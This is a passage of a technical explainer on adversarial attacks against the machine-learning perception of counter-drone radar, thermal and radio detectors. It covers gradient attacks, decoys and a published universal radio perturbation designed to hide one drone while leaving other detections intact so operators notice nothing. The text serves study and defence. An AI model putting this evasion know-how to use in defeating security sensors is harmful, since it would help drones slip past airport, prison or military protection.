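# Adversarial attacks on the machine perception of drones and counter-drone systems

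## How machine learning recognises drones, and what an adversarial input is

A counter-drone system combines sensors, software and operators to detect, track, identify and sometimes stop unwanted drones. Airports, prisons, stadiums and military bases have reason to want one, because small drones are cheap, easy to fly and hard to spot by eye. Much of the software relies on machine learning. A model learns from labelled recordings which echoes, signals or pixels indicate a drone and which indicate a bird, instead of following rules written by an engineer. Many drones also carry machine-learning models to find things on the ground, follow them or avoid collisions.

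Many studies have shown that someone who can influence what a sensor receives can sometimes calculate a small change that makes these models give a wrong answer, often with high confidence. The changed input is called an adversarial input, or an "adversarial example" in many papers.

### From an echo to a decision

The US Department of Homeland Security's *Counter-UAS Selection Considerations* (2025), a webinar for first responders, divides counter-drone work into four steps: detect, track, classify or identify, and mitigate. ("UAS", for unmanned aircraft system, is the official term for a drone with its controls.) Suppose something small is moving two kilometres from a runway. In most systems, a radar detects it first. A detection is only a sensor's report of a possible target, which may be a gull or an airliner, depending on the settings. A tracker then joins successive detections into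 a path, called a track. Thales's Gamekeeper drone-surveillance radar updates its tracks about every 0.27 seconds.

Next, the system has to classify a great many objects. *A Review of Automatic Classification of Drones Using Radar* (Ahmad, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports that a Gamekeeper radar formed an average of between about 6,500 and 11,200 tracks an hour within 7.5 kilometres, depending on which of six sites it was at. Few of these tracks are drones. Most of the rest are cars, pedestrians and birds, and a bird can match a small drone in size, height and speed. A classifier therefore has to reject nearly everything it receives. At 8,000 tracks an hour, wrongly flagging one track in a thousand would give operators eight false alarms an hour.

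Speed, height and the shape of the path all help the classifier, but drones and birds overlap on each of them. The propellers give a better clue. A moving object shifts the frequency of a radar echo in proportion to its speed (the Doppler effect), and spinning blades add fainter shifts on either side of the one from the drone's body. Radar engineers call this pattern micro-Doppler. It can be plotted over time as an image called a spectrogram, and a convolutional neural network (a type of model widely used for images) can learn to sort spectrograms into drones and birds. However, Ahmad and colleagues note that the echo from the blades can be 15 to 20 decibels weaker than the echo from the body, which is between a thirtieth and a hundredth of the power. The blade echo fades quickly with distance, and plastic or carbon blades weaken it further.

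The classifier gives each class a confidence score between 0 and 1. Once the score for "drone" passes a threshold, the system can turn a camera towards the object, a second model can mark it in the image, and an operator can check it. Identification is more specific than classification and establishes details such as the drone's exact make and model or its modem's address, although manufacturers and agencies often use the two words interchangeably.

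People then decide how to respond. Local police in the United States mostly look for the pilot and ask them to land. Other options include jamming the radio link and using nets or interceptor drones. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that if a drone is flying at 15 metres a second towards an airport's approach path, controllers have only two minutes to act when the radar classifies it 1.8 kilometres away, and four minutes at twice that distance.

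Radar sends out radio waves and measures the reflections, which give an object's distance, direction, speed and apparent size. Radio receivers transmit nothing and pick up the signals between drone and pilot. *Counter-UAS Operations*, a guide from the American government task force JIATF 401, explains that they measure a signal's frequency, bandwidth, power, modulation and timing, and that software compares the result with a library of known drones. A learned classifier can make that comparison in place of fixed rules. *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats using Radars* (Khawaja, Ezuma and colleagues, 2022) notes that this method misses drones that fly a pre-set route without a radio link. Microphones record the sound of motors and propellers, which a model can classify in much the same way as a radar spectrogram. Visible-light cameras record a drone's appearance,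 and infrared cameras record its heat (Center for the Study of the Drone, *Counter-Drone Systems*, 2019). The learned model for both kinds of camera is usually an object detector.

Measured performance without an attack depends heavily on what the testers count. Ahmad and colleagues ran an experimental classifier on recordings from 25 drone trials with more than 55,000 tracks. It recognised 98% of the drones at least once, after about nine seconds on average, and gave the right class 83% of the time, with 3.4 false alarms an hour. Those figures are counted from when the radar starts tracking a drone, so they leave out drones it never found. The Department of Homeland Security field-tested a cheaper short-range radar, also with a learned model for identification, and included drones that the radar missed. That radar located the drone at least once in 65% of flights, and it classified or identified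 the drone correctly 20 times out of 132, which is 15% (the slides give 11%). The two tests used different radars in different places, so the difference in results cannot be attributed to the models alone. However, a classifier's performance may already be poor before anyone attacks it.

### Models on board a drone

A drone's own models interpret its surroundings. An object detector finds vehicles, people or buildings in images from a downward-facing camera. A tracker starts with a box that a person or a detector has drawn around one target, then searches each new frame for the best match. Some drones estimate distance from camera images to avoid obstacles, and a learned model can make these estimates. Interceptor drones, which are built to chase and ram or net another drone, are also likely to carry tracking sensors, according to the Department of Homeland Security.

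Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, describe autonomous machines in general as layers of perception, planning and control, each feeding the next with little human oversight. A drone that follows a car steers by the position of the car's box in the frame. If the box drifts left, the drone turns left; if the box shrinks, a simple controller treats the car as further away and speeds the drone up. The drone's movement then changes the next picture, forming a closed loop in which an error in one frame can grow or correct itself. A ground camera that shows a box to an operator has no such loop unless the system also uses the box to steer the camera.

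### What an object detector reports

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class and four numbers that give the position of a corner, the height and the width. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* that many detectors add a confidence score for each class and an "objectness" score, the estimated probability that the box contains any object. Internally, the detector produces far more boxes than it reports. It drops those below a confidence threshold, and where several boxes cover the same object, most designs keep only the highest-scoring one, a step called non-maximum suppression.

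Somebody has to choose the threshold, and a lower one finds more drones but produces more false alarms. The threshold also determines how far an attacker must lower a drone's score to hide it. If a detector gives a drone a confidence of 0.55 and the threshold is 0.5, lowering the score by only 0.06, to 0.49, removes the drone from the operator's list.

Testers score a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people drew. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for a perfect match, and a common rule counts a detection as correct from 0.5 upwards. This threshold is harder to meet for distant drones because they appear small in the image, so a slight error in position removes much of the overlap. If a drone fills a box of 10 by 10 pixels and the predicted box is the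 same size but three pixels too far right and three too low, the boxes share 49 pixels and cover 151. The overlap is 0.32, so the detection counts as a miss. The same error with boxes of 100 by 100 pixels gives an overlap of 0.89.

Average precision combines two things, how many of the real objects the detector finds and how many of its reports are right. Suppose that some test images contain four drones and the detector returns five boxes. In order of confidence the first, second and fourth are correct, the other two are false, and one drone never gets a box. At each correct box the tester works out the share of reports so far that are right: 1, then 1, then three quarters. These add up to 2.75, and division by the four real drones gives an average precision of 0.69. (Benchmarks smooth the calculation in different ways, so exact values vary.)

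The missed detection rate is the share of real targets that the detector fails to report. In this example it is 25% if the threshold lets all five boxes through, and 50% if only the top two pass. Average precision stays at 0.69 because it covers all thresholds. For an operator who works at one fixed threshold, the missed detection rate is the measure that matters. A fall in average precision does not reveal it, because average precision can fall when the detector misses more drones, reports more false boxes, or places boxes less accurately.

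### The definition of an adversarial input

An adversarial input is the result of an optimisation. The attacker starts from a real input and searches, within a limit, for the change that does the most damage to the model's answer. In the notation of Nguyen and colleagues:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta} L_{adv}(x+\delta,\, y;\, \Theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x+\delta,\, x) < \epsilon$$

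Here $x$ is the original input, such as an image or a stretch of radio signal, $y$ is the correct answer, and $\Theta$ is the model's parameters, its internal numbers. The attacker's change to the input is $\delta$. The function $L_{adv}$ gets smaller as the model's output gets closer to the error the attacker wants. The function $d$ measures how far the changed input is from the original, and $\epsilon$ is the limit on that distance.

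The form of the limit depends on the sensor. For a digital image, it is often the most that any one pixel may change. For a radio signal, it is commonly the power of the added signal relative to the original. A printed pattern may use any colour a printer can produce but has to stay within its allotted area, and its designer usually optimises it over many distances, angles and lighting conditions. The search distinguishes an adversarial input from a decoy, which imitates a target without such a calculation, and from the ordinary errors a model makes on weather or drones unlike those in its training data.

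To carry out the search, most attackers with access to the model use its gradient, a list that gives, for each input value, how much the model's error would grow if that value rose slightly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method. It moves every input value by the full amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever increases the error:

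$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\Theta, x, y)\right)$$

where $J$ is the error that the model's developers minimised in training. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such small changes can have a large effect. For example, a very simple model might take 1,000 inputs, each between 0 and 1, multiply each by a weight of either plus 0.1 or minus 0.1, and add up the results. A total above zero means "drone", and a total below zero means "bird". An attacker who knows the weights can lower each input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raise each input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so together the 1,000 changes lower it by 1.0. An object that scored 0.6 and was classified as a drone now scores minus 0.4 and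 is classified as a bird.

Random changes of the same size also move the total by 0.001 each, but about half raise it and half lower it, so most of the effect cancels. The typical remaining change grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so here it is 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03. Random noise would have to be about thirty times larger to move the total by 1.0. This gap widens as the number of inputs grows, and a camera image has millions of inputs.

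The square-root relationship holds well beyond this toy model. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that for an input with $d$ values, random noise has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the worst-case change before it alters the label. The proof covers linear models and non-linear ones whose boundary between classes does not bend too sharply, and results from real image networks closely matched the prediction. They also analysed an intermediate case, in which the attacker can change the input only along a limited set of randomly chosen directions. If the number of directions is 1% of $d$, the attacker needs a change about ten times the worst-case size, which may still be too small to notice in a high-resolution image. Someone trying to fool a counter-drone sensor rarely controls the whole input, so this case is closer to their position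 than either random noise or the worst-case change, although a patch on a drone or an interfering transmitter is not a random set of directions.

Experiments with trained models show the same contrast between random noise and optimised disturbances. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to tell handwritten threes from sevens, and it misclassified 1.6% of them. When they used the fast gradient sign method to change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, the error rate rose to 99%. That is a large change, though people can still read the digits. They also trained a neural network on images with random noise of the same size, to test whether this would protect it. It still misclassified 86% or 90% of adversarial images, depending on the type of noise, against 89% for a similar network without the extra training. A radar or camera model that copes well with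 rain, static or a poor lens may therefore have no particular resistance to an optimised disturbance.

The linear example explains why many small changes can add up, but it is a less reliable guide to deep networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argued that deep networks fail because they are nearly linear around each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption by tracing how networks respond along a line from a normal image to its adversarial version, and found the response to be less linear in that direction than in a random one. The fast gradient sign method works anyway, but the simple arithmetic cannot be relied on to predict how large a change a given drone detector will tolerate. Finding that out takes an experiment on the detector itself.

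### What an attacker wants, knows and controls

An attacker can make an object detector miss a real target (vanishing), give it the wrong label (mislabelling) or detect a target where none exists (fabrication). Nguyen and colleagues describe how this choice changes the function that the attacker minimises. The optimisation lowers the objectness scores of the candidate boxes to hide an object, raises them to create one, and rewards the wrong class to mislabel one, in which case the box can stay where it was. *TOG* (2020) demonstrated all three attacks on YOLO and SSD, two widely used families of fast detectors, with images from two public benchmark collections. These attacks were digital, meaning that the attacker changed pixel values directly, with no camera, weather or distance in between.

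In a counter-drone system, the three overlap somewhat. If a radar classifier labels a drone as a bird, the system drops the track along with thousands of others and no camera turns towards it, so the drone is in practice hidden. Fabricated targets raise false alarms. Ahmad and colleagues warn that these distract operators and tie up the cameras meant for checking, and at an airport a false report of a drone can close the airspace. Nguyen and colleagues cite an attack that slows the software by producing so many false boxes that non-maximum suppression takes too long to sort them, which is a serious problem for any system that has to respond in real time. On board a drone, a false obstacle could cause a swerve or a stop, and a hidden obstacle could cause a collision.

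Researchers also sort attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals. Some black-box attackers can submit inputs and see the bounding boxes and scores, which lets them improve a disturbance by trial and error. Others build the attack on a substitute model, or on several at once, and hope it transfers to the real one. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of network but not its parameters.

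Nguyen and colleagues rate black-box attacks as the hardest to carry out effectively, while NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls them the most practical in its classification of attacks on machine learning, because they assume so little about what the attacker knows. Both judgements can hold. A white-box result shows how badly a model can fail against a worst-case opponent, which is why NIST considers such tests worth running, but it does not show that an outsider could cause the failure. The black-box case is usually the realistic one for counter-drone systems, because manufacturers do not normally publish their models and a pilot outside the protected site cannot read the confidence scores on the operator's screen. An attacker has a much better starting point against a drone that runs a freely available detector.

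All the attacks described so far change only the input to a trained model. NIST calls this evasion and distinguishes it from poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with the training data or the model's parameters before deployment. One form of poisoning plants a backdoor. The attacker adds a pattern to some training examples, and the finished model then makes errors whenever that pattern appears. To exploit a backdoor, a pilot would need access to a developer's data or a supplier's model long before the flight, and would also have to present the pattern to the sensor during the flight. Evasion requires only that the pilot present a misleading input to the sensor during the flight.

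## Ordinary errors, decoys and adversarial inputs

A detector may miss a drone in a camera's field of view because the drone is too small or faint, because its pilot has disguised it, or because someone has put a pattern on its hull calculated to lower the detector's confidence score. The operator sees the same empty screen in all three cases, but only the third would be evidence about adversarial inputs.

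### Two questions that separate the causes

A perception system's wrong answer is an ordinary error if nobody shaped the input to mislead the system. Many ordinary errors come from distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A new camera, a different season or an unfamiliar type of drone can cause this shift.

An input meant to mislead is adversarial if its designer searched for it using a model or the model's outputs, even if that model was a substitute for the one under attack. Decoys can be made without a model, and so can disguises, which make a real target look like something else or blend into its surroundings.

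Both questions are about how the input came to exist, which investigators can rarely tell from a recording, but they can run some checks. To test for an ordinary error, they can fly a plain drone of the same type at the same distance, against the same background, and see whether the detector misses that too. If a suspected decoy also fools a human observer, or a sensor that uses no learned model, it probably works by resemblance. To test a suspected adversarial pattern, they can replace it with a random pattern of the same size and colours. If the error persists, the optimisation did not cause it.

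### Drones missed with no attacker present

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center measured how often detectors miss drones when nobody interferes. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, used thermal (infrared) images, which cameras can also take at night. They took three public collections:

- CST Anti-UAV has about 238,000 frames from 220 sequences, filmed from rotating platforms and from drones, in varied weather and landscapes.
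- Hamburg2 has about 66,000 images of flights at a harbour and a university campus, which two different cameras filmed at the same time.
- LRDDv3 has about 30,000 images of drones filmed from another drone at up to 200 metres. It shows heat in false colours, while the other two collections use shades of grey.

The team trained seven detectors, four sizes of YOLOv8 and three of the newer YOLO11, from scratch with the same settings. They counted a box as a report if its confidence was at least 0.25. They tested the detectors on sequences not used in training.

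On CST, the second-smallest YOLOv8 had the lowest missed detection rate, 41.9%, but 36.7% of its reports were false. The largest YOLO11 missed 47.1% of drones with 4.7% false reports, and the largest YOLOv8 missed 53.7% with 3.0%. Lenhard and colleagues attribute the smaller model's low miss rate to a more permissive operating point, meaning that it reports more detections, both true and false, rather than to better detection overall.

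The choice of threshold is part of the problem. The largest YOLOv8 had an average precision of 0.75 (counting a box as correct if it had an overlap of at least 0.25), and a detector cannot reach that value unless it finds about three quarters of the drones at some threshold. It must have drawn boxes around many of the drones it missed but scored them too low to report. A lower threshold would recover some of these drones but, as usual, produce more false alarms.

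The misses were also very unevenly spread. The table breaks down the missed detection rate of the largest YOLOv8 on the CST test images by background, the size of the drone's box in pixels, and whether the images showed thermal crossover, which happens when a drone is about as warm as whatever is behind it.

| Condition | Drones missed |
|---|---|
| Water behind the drone | 11.9% |
| Sky | 22.2% |
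| Mountains | 51.1% |
| Jungle | 58.2% |
| Buildings | 64.3% |
| Urban areas | 67.8% |
| Box smaller than 8 × 8 pixels | 70.5% |
| 8 × 8 to 16 × 16 | 45.2% |
| 16 × 16 to 32 × 32 | 34.3% |
| 32 × 32 to 96 × 96 | 69.0% |
| No thermal crossover | 37.7% |
| Thermal crossover | 65.3% |

The detector did badly on the smallest drones because of its limited resolution. YOLO divides an image into a grid whose finest cells are 8 pixels wide, so a smaller drone does not fill even one cell. The detector also did badly on the largest drones, which made up no more than 1% of the labelled examples, so it had little chance to learn them. Although buildings formed the background in 43% of the training frames, the detector still missed nearly two thirds of the drones in front of them. Thermal crossover affected more than half of the labelled drones. These conditions overlap (a distant drone is small and may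 also be in front of a warm façade), and Lenhard and colleagues caution that they cannot fully separate the effects with their data.

Distribution shift can make a detector miss almost every drone. The largest YOLOv8, trained on CST, missed 63.9% of the drones in Hamburg2 and 99.9% of those in LRDDv3. But a detector trained on LRDDv3 did better on Hamburg2 than one trained on Hamburg2 itself, with an average precision of 0.746 against 0.685. The false colours may explain some of this asymmetry, but LRDDv3 also differs in viewpoint and scenery, so the experiment does not isolate the cause.

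Hamburg2 allows a cleaner comparison because its two cameras filmed the same flights, although from different viewpoints. A detector trained on InfraTec images scored 0.614 on FLIR images, close to the 0.625 of a detector trained on FLIR images. But a detector trained on FLIR images scored only 0.459 on InfraTec images, compared with 0.690 for one trained on InfraTec images. A site that replaces its thermal camera could therefore lose a good part of its detection performance, even if the drones and the weather stay the same.

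The choice of training data affected accuracy much more than the choice of detector. Average precision on CST ranged from 0.648 to 0.759 across the seven detectors, but from 0.131 to 0.747 when the team used only the largest YOLOv8 and varied the training collection. Even within one collection, the training and test data differ somewhat. Jungle scenes made up 4% of the CST training frames and 19% of the test frames, and the Hamburg2 detector was trained on images from the harbour and tested on images from the campus.

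Some of the detector's errors would look suspicious to anyone checking for an attack, although nobody had tampered with the images. In one sequence, the detector lost a drone when the camera automatically adjusted its contrast, even though the drone was still plainly visible in the following frames. In another, it reported letters from the camera's on-screen display as drones. It also labelled an aircraft as a drone while missing the real drone in the same image.

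The benchmark is a limited guide to systems in use because the detectors were not commercial products, the collections contain some labelling mistakes, and the scores are for single frames. A counter-drone system processes many frames of each flight, but its misses are unlikely to be independent from one frame to the next. If they were, a detector that misses 53.7% of drones in each frame would miss the same drone in ten consecutive frames only about 0.2% of the time. Lenhard and colleagues found that misses cluster in particular parts of a scene, such as vegetation or the front of a building, so a drone that stays in front of a building may go unreported for a long time.

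### Reading an attack result against the baseline

Suppose a tester puts an optimised pattern on a drone, flies it in front of buildings, and finds that a thermal detector misses it in 64 of 100 frames. The pattern may have had no effect, because the largest YOLOv8 missed 64.3% of ordinary drones against buildings. The same 64 misses over water, where the baseline miss rate is 11.9%, would be strong evidence of an effect.

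If $m_0$ is the missed detection rate without the attack and $m_1$ the rate with it, the share of otherwise detected drones that the attack hid is roughly

$$\frac{m_1 - m_0}{1 - m_0}$$

The formula assumes that the attack never makes the detector find a drone it would have missed. For an attack that raises the missed detection rate to 70%, it gives 35% if the baseline rate is 53.7%, and 66% if the baseline is 11.9%. The 70% figure therefore can't be interpreted without the baseline.

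Some experimenters test only on images in which the detector had already found the target. This is a fair way to isolate the effect of an attack, but it leaves out the difficult images, so the success rate does not measure how many drones the system would miss in total. Others compare an attacked image with a clean one in which the drone carries no pattern. But a pattern also covers part of the drone and changes its colour or temperature, so a drone with an unoptimised pattern of the same size is a better comparison.

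The baseline also matters to the attacker. In the CST images, the gap between water and urban areas was 56 percentage points, so a pilot who can fly in front of buildings might gain more from that route than from a pattern that took weeks to calculate.

### Decoy drones over Ukraine

The best-documented deception of drone-detection sensors comes from the war in Ukraine. Ukraine's Defence Intelligence said in November 2024 that Russia had launched more than 2,000 drones the month before, and it estimated that about half were decoys or false targets, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Defence Intelligence of Ukraine says Russia deploys decoy drones with foreign-made details* (2024). One common type, the Parodiya, has no warhead and is much smaller and cheaper than the Shahed attack drone. It carries a Luneburg lens, a layered sphere that focuses incoming radar waves onto a reflector and sends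 them back the way they came, which gives the small drone the strong echo of a large one. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia uses Parodiya decoy drones again during attack on Kyiv Oblast* (2026) reported that the Parodiya was still flying over Kyiv Oblast in May 2026.

The Associated Press report *Operation False Target* traced the programme to a factory in Russia's Alabuga economic zone. An anonymous source familiar with Russian drone production told the agency that Russia conceived the plan in late 2022 and that the factory was making about 40 decoys and 10 armed drones a day. The factory's engineers sometimes attached a silver-painted foam ball to make a drone seem larger on radar. Yurii Ihnat, a Ukrainian air force spokesman, said that an incoming drone is "just a point on the radar" with a speed, a direction and an altitude, and that his forces cannot identify it in flight. They therefore have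 to jam it or shoot at it.

Several sources put the share of decoys at around half, but all of them rely on Ukrainian officials, a Ukrainian electronics expert or the unnamed insider. The Associated Press's own count of drones launched in October 2024, at least 1,889, includes both decoys and armed drones. The reports describe a lens found in wreckage and the effect officials say it has, but none gives measured echoes for both a Parodiya and a Shahed. The benefit to Russia is also hard to quantify. Defense Express, a Ukrainian military outlet quoted by Ukranews, judged the decoys much less effective than Moscow could have hoped but gave no figure.

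Official success rates do not always separate armed drones from decoys. The General Staff of Ukraine's armed forces reported in *Success rate over 87%* (October 2026) that it had neutralised 2,282 of 2,597 drones in a week. The total includes Parodiya and Gerbera drones, which are known as decoys, so the rate for armed drones could be higher or lower.

It is also doubtful that these decoys fooled a learned classifier. Ihnat described a radar that provides too little information to tell decoys from armed drones, and commanders who fire at everything because they cannot risk letting an armed one through. The decoys work even when commanders know that half the targets are harmless. An analyst quoted by CEPA, a think tank, said that machine learning could eventually help separate decoys from armed drones by size, motor sound and flight pattern, which suggests that defenders were not yet relying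 on it. The decoys are good evidence that cheap imitation defeats a sensor with limited information, but little evidence of how a trained classifier would respond.

### Tyres on parked bombers

In August 2023, satellite images showed Russian Tu-95 bombers at the Engels-2 air base with car tyres laid over their wings and fuselages. The evidence that the tyres defeat artificial intelligence is weaker than commentators have since suggested.

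At first, nobody outside Russia knew what the tyres were for. A NATO military official told CNN that the alliance believed they were meant to protect against drones, but said, "We don't know if this will have any effect." In Ukrinform's *Russia covering aircraft with car tires will unlikely protect them from drones*, a drone manufacturer suggested that the tyres might reduce the bombers' heat signature but that infrared cameras would still detect the aircraft. The War Zone's *Russia really is using tires to protect its bombers from attack* proposed that the tyres might confuse missiles that compare an infrared image of the target with a stored one, and noted that their effectiveness was unknown.

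A year later, the headline of The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) said the US military had confirmed the outlet's theory. The source was a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, at a public discussion. In the transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), she says many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above if someone puts tyres on top of its wings, which she calls a "sort of classic unclassified example". She does not mention Russia, missiles or any test in that remark. The word of an official who may well have seen results supports the idea that tyres can disrupt a vision model, but it does not establish why Russian crews put them on aircraft or whether a weapon ever missed because of them.

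The closest thing to a measurement is in The Aviationist's *Some Of The Russian Tu-95s Covered With Car Tires Miss Engines* (2023), which observed that the tyres seemed to have changed how the bombers looked in satellite radar images. But a changed image may still be easy to recognise, and nobody ran those images through a classifier. Also, a missile that matches images against a stored reference does not necessarily contain a learned model.

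Moore was concerned about how quickly a model can be updated. If users need six months to retrain it for aircraft with tyres, she argued, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day and break it again. Central Command was therefore about to test whether its staff could label new images and retrain vision models without the supplier's engineers. An enemy who disguises aircraft this way is deliberately causing a distribution shift. Like a thermal detector used with an unfamiliar camera, the model fails because it has not learned from similar images. Retraining on new examples should help in both cases, but an enemy, unlike a camera, can respond by changing the images again.

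### Cases near the boundary

A film-maker might fly a gull-shaped drone to get close to wildlife. If an airport camera system labels it a bird, the system has made an ordinary error. A smuggler who flies the same drone into a prison yard to get the same label is using a disguise. If the smuggler also photographs the drone in a dozen colour schemes, runs each photograph through a freely available detector and keeps the scheme with the lowest score for "drone", the result counts as an adversarial input, though a dozen trials is a very weak search. It may fool only the camera, since its propellers would still produce the blade echoes that radar classifiers look for.

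The striped Russian trucks in Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* are similarly hard to classify. Their paint resembles the dazzle camouflage of First World War ships and might hide them from Ukrainian drones. The stripes are adversarial if the painters first tested designs on a detector, and a disguise if they chose them by eye. The experts Chapple consulted expect any vivid pattern to be useful only for a short time.

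**A new model of drone.** A classifier that was not trained on a particular drone may call it a bird or assign it to the wrong type. That is an ordinary error, even in wartime, unless the maker chose the design to mislead the classifier. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* reported that in November 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described an enlarged version of the Gerbera decoy with a 25-kilogram warhead and a range of 1,200 kilometres. The changes the agency described concern range and payload. A classifier trained to label every Gerbera a harmless decoy could recognise the new version's shape correctly and still dangerously mislabel it as harmless, because that label no longer fits every Gerbera. Training it on more pictures of the old version would not correct the label.

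A printed human figure can be a decoy or an adversarial input, depending on how it was made. Russian troops have placed mannequins in trenches to draw the attention of Ukrainian drones, according to *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026). A mannequin or a life-size photograph of a person is a decoy because it resembles a person to both people and machines. An optimisation can also produce something that a model takes for a human figure, such as the umbrella pattern designed in *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) to mislead the trackers on drones that follow people. If an optimisation happened to produce a picture that anyone would recognise as a person, the picture would still be an adversarial input because of how it was made.

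To test whether the optimisation contributed anything, an experimenter can show the detector an ordinary photograph of a person, printed at the same size and seen from the same distance. If the photograph fools the detector just as well, the attack relies on resemblance and requires no knowledge of how the model works. If only the optimised figure fools it, the optimisation has found a weakness in the model that imitation would not have exposed.

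## Attacks on radio, radar and sound classifiers

Radio receivers, radars and microphones record how a wave changes over time, but classifiers often receive these recordings as images called spectrograms. An attacker can therefore borrow methods developed for photographs. However, the attacker can change the spectrogram only by adding a wave to those arriving at the sensor or by altering the wave that the drone emits or reflects, and many changes to a spectrogram do not correspond to any such wave.

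### From a radio recording to an image

The most direct evidence on radio detectors comes from Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel. Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, trained detectors for the 2.4 GHz band, which many drones share with Wi-Fi, and then designed a signal to hide one drone from them. ("RF" stands for radio frequency.)

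Their receiver took about 123 million samples a second. Each sample is a pair of numbers, called I and Q, which together give the strength of the radio wave at that instant and its phase, the point it has reached in its cycle. The software turns the samples into an image in four steps:

1. It cuts the recording into blocks of 1,024 samples, each lasting about eight millionths of a second.
2. It applies a Fourier transform to each block, which calculates how much of the signal lies at each of 1,024 frequencies.
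3. It keeps the strength at each frequency and discards the phase, then converts the strengths to decibels and scales them to between 0 and 1.
4. It places 1,024 blocks side by side, so that each column is a moment in time, each row is a frequency, and brightness shows strength.

The finished image covers about 8.5 milliseconds. A drone's transmission burst appears as a bright rectangle, and an object detector of the kind used for photographs draws a box around it. The left and right edges of the box give the start and end of the burst, the top and bottom edges give its frequency range, and the label gives the drone model. Because the detector can draw several boxes, it can separate drones that transmit at the same time, which a classifier that gives the whole recording one label cannot do.

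### Why an edited image may not be a possible signal

Suppose an attacker wants to darken one pixel of the spectrogram. The drone's wave has a strength of 10 at that frequency and moment, and the attacker can add a wave with a tenth of its power, or a strength of about 3.2. If the two waves arrive exactly out of step, they partly cancel and leave 6.8. If they arrive in step, they add up to 13.2 and the pixel gets brighter. At 2.4 GHz the wavelength is about 12 centimetres, so moving one of the transmitters 6 centimetres further from the receiver changes the result from 6.8 to 13.2. An attacker who edits pixels on a computer can ignore phase because the image no longer contains it, but an attacker with a transmitter has to account for it and in practice can rarely control individual pixels.

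Many spectrograms also use overlapping blocks, so each sample affects several columns. If successive blocks share three quarters of their samples, most samples appear in four columns, and an image in which only one of those columns has changed may match no recording. Gazit and colleagues did not face this problem because their blocks do not overlap. Transmitters add limits on power and bandwidth. On the way to the receiver, the signal also bounces off walls, drifts slightly in frequency and arrives at a time the attacker cannot set precisely.

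Attacks on music and radar classifiers also had to turn altered spectrograms back into signals. *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (2019) describes how Kereliuk and colleagues attacked classifiers of music genres through their spectrograms, using a standard reconstruction algorithm to make sure that each altered spectrogram could become sound again. *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples* (2023) attacked networks that recognise types of radar signal, and needed a separate method to convert the changed spectrogram back into a signal over time. The disturbance fooled the network it was built on every time, and fooled three larger networks of the same family in 56% to 67% of cases. The paper left limiting the disturbance in the time signal itself to later work.

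Many attacks on radio-based sensing only manipulate data inside the system. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) distinguishes these from attacks that add a disturbance to the physical signal. Its examples include systems that use Wi-Fi to recognise people's movements. In one physical attack, researchers added a disturbance to the opening part of Wi-Fi packets, the part the receiver uses to estimate how the room has altered the signal.

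### A signal designed to hide one drone

Gazit and colleagues optimised the radio signal instead of the spectrogram image, so they did not have to convert an altered image back into a signal. Each step in computing the spectrogram from the signal's samples is differentiable, so they could calculate how changing each sample would affect the detector's scores. Because the search only considered waveforms, a transmitter can send the result, within its power and bandwidth limits.

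An attacker cannot calculate a new disturbance for every image, because each image covers a few milliseconds of signal that the attacker has not yet seen. Gazit and colleagues therefore designed a universal perturbation, a short waveform that the transmitter repeats in a loop. They shifted its starting point at random in each round of the search so that it would work at any moment. A waveform that worked only when aligned with the drone's bursts would have scored badly in most rounds.

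The search minimised a sum of two terms:

$$L = L_{\text{evade}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{protect}}$$

Minimizing the first term hides the chosen drone. For every candidate box that overlaps sufficiently with one of the drone's bursts, the software calculates $-\log(1-s)$, where $s$ is the detector's confidence that the box contains that drone, and then averages the results. A box with a confidence of 0.9 adds about 2.3 to the sum before averaging, and one with a confidence of 0.1 adds about 0.1, so the search reduces the term most by weakening the boxes with the highest confidence. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, measures how much the disturbance changes the scores for all other drone models.

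The second term matters because operators would become suspicious if a counter-drone system suddenly stopped reporting every drone. If it keeps reporting the others, they have little reason to suspect a fault. Gazit and colleagues also limited the disturbance's average power to a tenth of the drone signal's power (10 decibels below it).

### Results on recorded signals

The team used four DJI drones: the Mavic 2 Zoom, Mavic Pro, Mavic Air and the larger Matrice 600. They recorded each drone separately in a room shielded from outside signals. To imitate a crowded band, they mixed the recordings digitally, shifted them to other frequencies and added random noise. They used 40% of the data to train the detectors under attack, another 40% to train the attacker's substitutes, and the rest for testing. Four of the five detectors were versions of YOLO, and the fifth was Faster R-CNN, an older design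 that first proposes regions of an image and then classifies them.

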